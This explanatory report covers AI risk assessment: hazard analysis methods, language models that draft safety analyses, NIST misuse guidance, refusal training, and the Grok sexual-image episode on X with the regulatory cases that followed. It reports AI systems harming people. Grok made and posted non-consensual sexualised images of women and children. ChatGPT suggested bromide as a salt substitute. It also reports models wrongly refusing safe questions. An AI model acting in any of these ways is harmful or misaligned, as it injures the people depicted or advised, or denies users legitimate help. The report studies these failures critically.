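Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the data stage had clear social or ethical implications. Some were already familiar, such as weak filters for adult content, which can lead to sexual images of people made without their consent. The researchers had not seen others discussed before, including one in the filter for non-English text. New words often come from marginalised groups, and a filter that doesn't recognise these words will remove them from the training data. The model may then be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. A developer could test for this in an afternoon by running the filter over a list of recent slang.

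The delays between teams also seemed new, as did the possibility that the demo would work well only for artists from some social and economic backgrounds. "New" means that the researchers knew of no earlier discussion. Companies seldom publish their internal problems, so their employees may have known about late requirements for years.

Rismani and colleagues did not check whether any of the failures had happened in a real product. They also had no comparison group, so a team that spent 60 hours brainstorming might have done as well. Outsiders can't examine all the findings, because the appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions for each of the first two stages. The study is good evidence that the methods identify specific, plausible problems that a developer can act on, but it does not show that they find more than other methods would.

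The choice of user also affects the results. The filmmaker in this analysis wants to please a client, and the worst thing the filmmaker does is choose a picture that could harm its audience. The analysis includes no user with a malicious aim, such as humiliating a classmate. An analyst could add such a person to the control diagram as someone who gives the model prompts, but neither method includes one by default. A developer that analyses only well-meaning users will mostly find the harms of ordinary use.

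### Why AI companies rarely used these methods

In interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the same group had already asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it for about ten. The answers are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering.

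Many practitioners liked the structure of these analyses, which their own assessments lacked. But product teams earn credit for launches, and a thorough analysis can delay a launch. Some ethics reviews were optional, and reviewers did not always have the power to act on what they found. It was often unclear who was responsible for a dataset or component that several teams used. One product manager thought companies would "need to hire an entirely new type of person" to do the work.

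The interviewees also saw difficulties that come from the technology. An analyst needs to know where and how people will use a system, but a general image or language model has no single use. Harms are also hard to score. One research scientist said that you may not know whether a future harm is 10 or 90 per cent likely. In an FMEA, that uncertainty could move the occurrence score, and with it the RPN, across most of its range. STPA avoids this problem because it needs no probabilities, but the team then needs another way to decide which hazards to deal with first.

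Lack of expertise can lead to small but harmful errors. The 2022 paper itself reverses the detection scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect. A team that copied this scale would give too low a priority to the failures that are hardest to detect. The group used the correct scale a year later.

Hospitals face these obstacles too. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports that hospitals use such methods unevenly even in radiotherapy, a highly regulated field, because they lack time, staff and expertise. More regulation of AI might therefore help less than its supporters expect, unless companies also pay people to do the analysis.

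Both methods also largely presuppose that the product should be built. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but would not answer the objection that nobody should automate the task.

### When every part works

A more basic objection to FMEA is that harm doesn't require a failure. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, argue that a system can be unsafe even when every component is reliable, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. They follow Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, who traces many accidents to poor control of a system rather than to a broken part.

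The main example is the software that many US states use to score patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The states want fewer overdose deaths, but the score is meant to reduce drug diversion, which is the illegal supply or abuse of prescription drugs. Opioid prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, while overdose deaths rose. These trends don't prove that the scores caused deaths, since many other things affect overdoses, but they are a reason to investigate the mismatch between the states' goal and the software's target. An analyst who checked only whether the software predicted diversion accurately would miss that mismatch.

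The lonely teenager with the homework assistant is a similar case. If every reply is kind and accurate, an FMEA of the replies would find no failures to list. An analyst using STPA could ask who is supposed to notice that the teenager has stopped seeing friends, and what that person or program can do about it. This seems to give STPA a clear advantage for analyzing interaction harm.

The objection is weaker against a broad FMEA. Rismani's team found the slang problem with FMEA as well as with STPA, because they analysed how people prepare the data and not only how the model performs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that also covers communication failures between AI agents, as well as human and organisational failures such as unclear rules for escalating a problem or people's tendency to trust automation too much. This makes the list much longer, but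 an analyst still has to recognise something as a failure before listing it, and might not see a chatbot's success at keeping people talking as a failure.

Developers can use both STPA and FMEA. In their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues suggest beginning with STPA, since the relations between teams and systems are often harder to change later than individual components are. People who know a particular process well, such as the staff who prepare the training data, can then do an FMEA of it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a later paper that Rismani worked on, adapts STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE. Rismani and colleagues developed it using three case studies and a trial with graduate students. The trial is some evidence that newcomers can learn the method, though the students did not have to meet a launch deadline.

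### Having a language model do the analysis

STPA quickly becomes laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Each action can go wrong in four ways, giving 80 possible unsafe control actions, and each of those can have four kinds of loss scenario, giving 320 scenarios. Several groups have therefore tried to use language models for the repetitive parts.

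In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They used it to list 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions, which the researchers said they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis.

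They warn that the volume soon becomes unmanageable and that developers may rely on the model too much. In their own example, they explored safeguards for poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent, but not for the hazard that could send a walker up a mountain in a storm. This was only an illustration of the method, but a busy team with 50 hazards to consider could make the same choice in earnest.

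Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested the quality of GPT-4o's output by giving it a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and having it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions (78 per cent) and 49 of the scenarios (98 per cent) both correct and useful. In two earlier studies with older models, about half of the output or less was correct.

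The 98 per cent figure is too high. The researchers had included hazards from other systems in the prompt, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The markers accepted all 22, including one about a satellite that fails to send back scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios were correct and useful, or 54 per cent, close to the earlier results. The aircraft brake example also came from a public handbook that GPT-4o may have seen in training.

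Results were worse for HAZOP, a related method in which engineers consider how a process, such as one in a chemical plant, might depart from its design. According to *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios that models wrote were semantically valid. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, usually instructions for staff rather than a safer design.

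These percentages measure how much of the output was right, but a developer also needs to know what the model missed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) chose a more informative design in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Their team of medical physicists, engineers and software developers used four language models to look for failure modes that experts had not already found in radiotherapy planning software. Because the model adds to the experts' list instead of replacing it, reviewers spend some time reading poor suggestions but may find one that prevents an accident.

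In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tackled omissions with a program that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Five models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions they produced per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

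A list four times as long may contain more real hazards or just more padding. The program automatically checks for vague wording, doubtful references to safety standards and missing links, but Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyse the same systems for comparison. Newer models may well do better than those in any of these tests, but the slots still depend on a control diagram that the model itself proposes. If the diagram leaves out someone whom the product could hurt or someone who might abuse it, the program can fill every slot and still leave that person out of the analysis.

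## Dangerous advice: judging the person, the request or the answer

Security specialists start with the person who wants to do harm, whom a hazard analysis can easily leave out. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, took this approach in its draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. It wrote a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

### Anticipating misuse before a model exists

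Developers cannot test a model they have not trained yet, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that they begin with "proxy models", similar models already in use, and find out how people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. Developers then use this evidence to forecast what the new model will be able to do and write a list of threat profiles.

A small gang that sends messages pretending to be from a bank, for example, has to find addresses, write convincing text, build a false login page and move the money before the bank notices. The developer works out which of these tasks the model would make easier. The model might help a great deal with the writing but not at all with moving the money, where the bank's transfer limits may matter more than anything the developer does. The developer also considers the gang's skills, funds and motives, and how many similar gangs there are.

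The developer then estimates the risk that the model adds beyond the tools criminals already have, which the draft calls marginal risk. In an invented example, 1,000 fraudsters each cheat 20 people a year without the model. With it, each cheats 30, and fraud becomes so easy that another 500 people take it up and also cheat 30 each. The number of victims rises from 20,000 to 45,000 a year, so the model adds 25,000. A developer that measured only how much the model helps existing fraudsters would count 10,000 of these and miss the 15,000 cheated by newcomers.

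The comparison is fair to developers because it doesn't blame them for fraud that would happen anyway. But the draft counts existing AI models among the tools already available, so it can miss harm that builds up over successive models. If ten models in a row each make fraudsters 10 per cent more productive than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, even though each fraudster ends up cheating 52 people instead of 20. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with what people could do without any AI.

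### From the estimate to a release

Once the developer has built the model, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, it recommends more realistic and expensive tests. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may have more time or expertise than the red team, so the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model.

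The two drafts differ on how the results should affect a release. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile and to release a model only if the risk was within their tolerance. The second draft asks them to match each dangerous capability with suitable safeguards, check that the safeguards work and assess the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, they should consider changing or delaying the release. The equivalent passage in the first draft also mentioned cancelling it. Both drafts recommend a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after the release.

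The change is close to what researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, had asked for. In their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), writing in their own names, argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a developer may release a model with a dangerous ability only if adequate safeguards are in place. Testing whether a model can complete a task is easier than estimating how many people would use it to hurt somebody.

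Schuett and colleagues are right about the estimates, but setting capability thresholds still requires a view of the likely harm, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to matter and which safeguards are adequate. They partly accept this, since they would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

Their other main concern was proportionality. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the draft's technical criteria of size and training method, and they thought few if any of these posed serious risks. They wanted the fullest precautions for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and a lighter version for the rest, with fewer and less detailed threat profiles. This would spare small companies a lot of paperwork. The compute threshold works less well for sexual images of real people,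 which the guidance also covers, because a fairly small image generator can produce them. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that image-only models might fall outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

### Whose expertise counts

The quality of a threat profile depends on how well its writers understand the people it describes. In their comments on the first draft, CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that work on civil liberties and the social effects of technology, asked the Institute to recommend consulting social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and likely victims as well as technical experts. An engineer may know how a model produces a fake nude image but know little about who makes such images, whom they target or how the images spread.

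They also objected that the first draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's false statements). They argued that people can exploit these faults deliberately, for instance to spread convincing falsehoods. A developer also cannot protect the targets of abuse without knowing who they are, and sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people.

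The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) called the second draft "a marked improvement" but still wanted more independent experts, because a developer's own staff have an interest in the result. Independence seems more important here than a wider range of expertise, since a company can hire both sociologists and chemists, and either may find it hard to tell their employer to postpone a launch.

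The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have finished it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. Five days after its release, President Trump had revoked the executive order that the draft cites as one of its legal bases. NIST has since turned to narrower questions. On 24 November 2026 it opened a consultation, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a first draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a system gives its user. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI.)

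### When the user means no harm

The second draft leaves out accidental harm, so a developer could follow all of this guidance and still release a model that gives a well-meaning person dangerous advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months.

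He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The doctors never saw his conversations, so they couldn't confirm what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

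A developer can't estimate how common such harm is from one case, but this one shows a weakness in looking for bad intent. The man had none, and somebody cleaning a swimming pool could also have asked about replacing chloride. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen if a person ate what the answer suggested.

Developers increasingly test health advice before release. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI worked with 262 doctors, who wrote marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. An answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance or lose them for giving a wrong dose. A language model marked the answers, and OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent while its older GPT-4o scored 32 per cent. This is a much better test than a multiple-choice medical exam, but it did not measure whether people could understand the answers or act on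 them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested that step in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems, from a set of ten written by doctors. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

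| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out details the model needed and did not always pick out the good suggestions from its replies. The participants were healthy people acting out a problem, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. The result is still strong evidence that a developer can't judge the safety of health advice from the model's medical knowledge alone. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but those tests did not predict the failures seen with real people.

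### A nurse, a novelist and a person in danger

People with very different reasons could use the same words to ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse may be checking a prescription, a novelist may need a plausible poisoning, and a father may have just found his daughter with an open packet. Somebody else may be thinking about suicide, and a very small number of people may want to kill a relative.

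A developer that tries to guess which of them is asking will mostly refuse the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people ask the question and 10 of them are would-be poisoners. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the poisoners and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would be doing well on so little information. It would still refuse about 500 other people along with 9 poisoners, so roughly 98 per cent of its refusals would go to people who meant no harm to anybody else, possibly including the father. The poisoner can also rephrase the question and claim to be a nurse.

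The poisoner gains little from the answer because medical reference works contain the same information, so the model adds almost nothing under the draft's test of marginal risk. But this test suits attackers better than people in distress. A suicidal person could also have found the information elsewhere, but a calm, immediate reply at two in the morning may affect them in a way that a reference book would not.

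A developer can instead check who the person is. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting especially risky capabilities to lower-risk users. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists access control among five current safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse. A hospital could reasonably give its nurses a version of the model that answers more fully. But novelists have no licence to show, and a father in an emergency has no time to prove his identity. Checks also link people's names to very private questions. CDT has a similar privacy concern about monitoring for misuse, and wants developers to use methods that show them only anonymised, aggregated data.

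### Refusals and safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to judge the request. The model answered in full if the user's intent seemed harmless and refused if it seemed malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue that this works for openly malicious requests but fails when the intent is unclear. The model may give every detail if it classifies the intent as harmless, or withhold even basic safety information if it doesn't.

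Their alternative is to judge the answer. The model should be as helpful as it can without breaking OpenAI's safety policy. It may answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. For the painkiller question, a good answer might give the maximum dose on the packet, explain that an overdose can cause serious damage before the person feels ill, and tell anyone who may have taken too much to call a poison centre or emergency services at once. That answer would help the father most and be enough for the novelist, and the nurse could look up the rest.

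During training, each answer receives a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so a bare "I can't help with that" scores low. A very useful but plainly dangerous answer gets 0 overall because its safety score is 0. Multiplying the scores is better than adding them, which would let usefulness make up for danger. Scores in the middle are more of a problem, because a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.5, while a perfectly safe but cautious answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4 gets only 0.4. The method therefore depends on scoring severe harm strictly.

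To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, with the earlier o3, which learned to refuse. They also ran a controlled experiment with models that differed in their safety training. The requests included harmless ones, malicious ones and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either purpose. In both comparisons, safe completions made the models safer, especially on dual-use requests, and considerably more helpful. The unsafe answers they still gave tended to be less severe.

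The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, since those models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Both comparisons measure whether answers followed OpenAI's policy, not what people did after reading them. The lower severity matters most here, because a model trained to choose between full help and refusal gives full help when it misjudges someone. A model that has learned to leave out the most dangerous details may do less damage when it makes the same mistake.

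Judging the answer also has limits. Someone can ask for a dangerous procedure in small, harmless-looking pieces, perhaps from several accounts. A check on each answer will also miss a risk that appears only over a long conversation. Intent still matters when the user states it. If a man writes that he wants to hurt his wife and then asks when her office closes, the model should not tell him, even though the closing time is otherwise harmless information.

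### The cost of refusing too much

A company can easily mistake refusals for safety because it can count them, while the people it failed to help usually leave without complaining. Some will find the information on a worse website, and someone who has taken a drug and is afraid of the police may not ask again.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse safe questions. It contains 250 safe questions, many with words that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. Current models do much better on questions this simple. The design remains useful because it includes both kinds of question, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score only on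 the unsafe ones.

Anthropic reported alongside its list of harms that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than the model before it. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the older model wrongly refused 100 in every 1,000 reasonable requests, the newer one refused 45 fewer, but if the older model refused only 10, the difference was four or five. A developer should publish both models' rates of unnecessary refusal and the share of harmful requests that each answered, because the easiest way to cut unnecessary refusals is to refuse less of everything.

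Even in those numbers, every refusal would count the same. A novelist who gets no answer loses ten minutes, but refusing the father with the open packet may do much more harm. A developer could weight wrongful refusals by severity, as it would any other harm, and test emergency questions separately so that it notices failures there even when the average is good.

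## Grok's sexualised images and the duty to assess risk before launch

Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a developer loses little by refusing, even without knowing who is asking. At the end of 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, carried out an enormous number of these requests in public on X, the social network that xAI also owned.

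### Eleven days on X

In late December, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures on the site with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Users could also ask Grok's own X account to alter a photo, and the account posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children in photos, or to show them in bikinis and sexual poses.

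On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures but did not change what a subscriber could ask for. About a week later X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

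### How many images, and of what

Three groups tried to measure what Grok was producing. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not. They checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covers a separate set of more than 20,000 images.

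| Study | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The shares differ partly because the groups used different definitions. In the AI Forensics set, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which comes to about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the newspaper's figure. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research, so it is useful that its findings roughly agree with those of two other groups.

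The estimate for children is based on far fewer pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and a person checked each one. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These figures are easy to overstate. The Center counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not see the requests or the original photos, so it could not tell how many people had consented or were already wearing a bikini. Its figure of 23,000 is an estimate, not a minimum, and covers sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), however, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child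 sexual abuse.

In a smaller study of the requests, reported by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Those posts may not be typical, so the fraction can't reliably be applied to the 3 million. But together with the larger counts, the finding leaves little doubt that a very large number of the images were non-consensual.

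### What X and xAI could have known

Fake sexual images were an old problem by then, including on X. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely there that the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok was responding to requests posted under women's photos by generating pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis. That August, a reporter for The Verge chose the "spicy" setting in Grok's video tool and got a video of Swift topless without asking for nudity.

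Rismani's hazard analysis of image generators and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance had also warned of sexual images made without consent. When Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case against X, it noted that it had already fined an AI "nudification" site for poor age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

The Institute's threat profile would have been easy to fill in. The task is to make a sexual picture of a real person. Any X user could attempt it, out of malice or boredom, and needs no technical skill, only a few words typed under a photo. The harm comes from Grok posting the result where the target, her colleagues and her children can see it. A tester with photos of ten consenting employees could have found out in a morning whether the safeguards worked.

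Nobody could have predicted that Grok's account would post 4.4 million images in nine days, but an assessor did not need to predict that total to judge the risk. The account was already posting about 35,000 images a day before the surge. If only one in a hundred had undressed somebody, that would have been about 350 a day, even before one-click editing made such requests easier. For a harm this serious, that rate is high enough to justify delaying a feature.

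Vergnolle reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small may well have foreseen the problem but been unable to do much about it, which would be a different failure from not foreseeing it.

### Were the users responsible?

In early January, X's Safety account warned that people who use Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. X referred the BBC to this statement when Ofcom opened its investigation, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

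This view has some merit. The users chose the photos and typed the requests, and many of them plainly meant to humiliate someone. Other photo editors can make similar pictures, and few people would blame the maker of a general editing program for every forgery. Punishing abusers is also reasonable in itself.

But X and xAI did more than supply a tool, because their chatbot made the pictures and its account published them. A user's request for an illegal image harms nobody if the chatbot refuses it. The companies also had a great deal of control over the number of pictures, which rose sharply after they added a feature and fell after they restricted it.

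The earlier existence of nudification apps is also a weaker defence for X under the test of marginal risk than it might seem. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that those apps had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The difference between that total and Grok's suggests that Grok brought in people who would never have looked for such a forum, though it does not measure relative harm, because explicit videos are not equivalent to bikini pictures.

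The Pennsylvania Attorney General, Dave Sunday, called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said xAI should have dealt with it before release. His view is the better one, because more than one party can be responsible for a deliberate act, and a company that can easily foresee and prevent an abuse has its own duty to prevent it.

### Britain: an assessment before a significant change

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services where users share content must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content there, and must update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) dates the first duty from 16 March 2025, nine months before the surge.

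Other duties depend on the assessment. X must use proportionate measures to keep people from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, take such content down quickly once it knows about it, and manage the risks that its latest assessment identified. If the assessment omits a new image tool, X may have no plan for managing the tool's risks.

A risk assessment can become misleading as soon as a service adds an image generator. Many services look for child abuse images by hash-matching, in which software compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known images. This can work fairly well against people who share old material, but it cannot detect an image that a chatbot has just made. A company that had rated its risk as low because of hash-matching would therefore have to redo the assessment.

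Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February and March its researchers audited X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, but this fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had corrected it. Ofcom therefore set aside the duties specific to children, including the children's risk assessment, without making a finding on them.

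Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional decision on the rest, but has promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, so Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. This gap matters because X's January restrictions did not apply to the standalone app and website. A man who uses either one to make a fake nude of a colleague and emails it to her does her much the same harm as if he had made it on X.

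### The EU: an assessment before a critical feature

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to people's physical or mental well-being, and to take measures against those risks. They must also assess the risks before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

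On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it had submitted a report on those risks beforehand.

The DSA's trigger is partly circular, because a company has to make some judgement about a feature's risk before it can decide whether the impact is critical enough to need an assessment. A company that thinks its safeguards are good may decide that it is not. The British test seems easier to apply, because letting anybody edit anybody else's photo with one click is a significant change to a social network whether or not it turns out to be dangerous.

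X had published three annual risk reports by December 2026, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to X, which would not protect a child whose photo someone else had altered.

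Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessment. Her article is an opinion piece based on a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not ruled on the point. The opposite view seems hard to defend, though, at least for the account that posts on X, because a platform that could leave out any feature could pass every assessment by omitting the risky ones.

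A case against Meta gives some idea of how strict the Commission might be. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticises Meta for failing to assess properly how severe and how probable scam advertisements were, and for not examining tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-made endorsements by public figures. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply. But if the Commission applies the same standard to X, a general entry on abuse material will not be enough, and X will have to show that it had considered people asking Grok to undress somebody.

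The Commission has also classed ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. So the duty to assess critical features in advance now also covers a chatbot that isn't part of a social network.

### Eleven months later

By early December 2026, neither European regulator had decided whether X had carried out the required assessment. There was also evidence that the fixes had not fully worked. In *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June on new research in which users could still make deepfake nudes. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised pictures even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). Refusing those requests should have been easy,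 because the users had stated the lack of consent, which a model usually has to infer.

In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January demanding further action, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, which now belong to SpaceX. The two states allege that the companies avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to Rankin's Associated Press report, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Virginia also accuses X of falsely assuring users that their data and images would be safe. No court has tested these claims yet.

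### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act takes its structure from product-safety law. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow much the same steps as the ISO/IEC guide. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the system's intended purpose, estimate those risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them in essentially the guide's order, and repeat the process throughout the product's life.

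This almost certainly didn't apply to Grok's image editor, though if it had, xAI would have had great difficulty leaving out the bikini requests. The Act classifies most systems by intended purpose, and its list of high-risk purposes includes screening job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and controlling borders. A chatbot or image editor sold for general use has none of these purposes. An employer can bring a general chatbot under the high-risk rules by adapting it to rank job applicants, but misuse doesn't change a product's intended purpose, even if a million people use an image editor to humiliate women. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse therefore helps little with products sold for general use, which people can misuse in the most ways.

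Such products are still subject to transparency duties, including labelling deepfakes. A label may stop viewers from believing that a picture is real, but the woman in it still has to live with other people having seen it.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models whose capabilities could pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has such capabilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a risk framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, test the model, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents.

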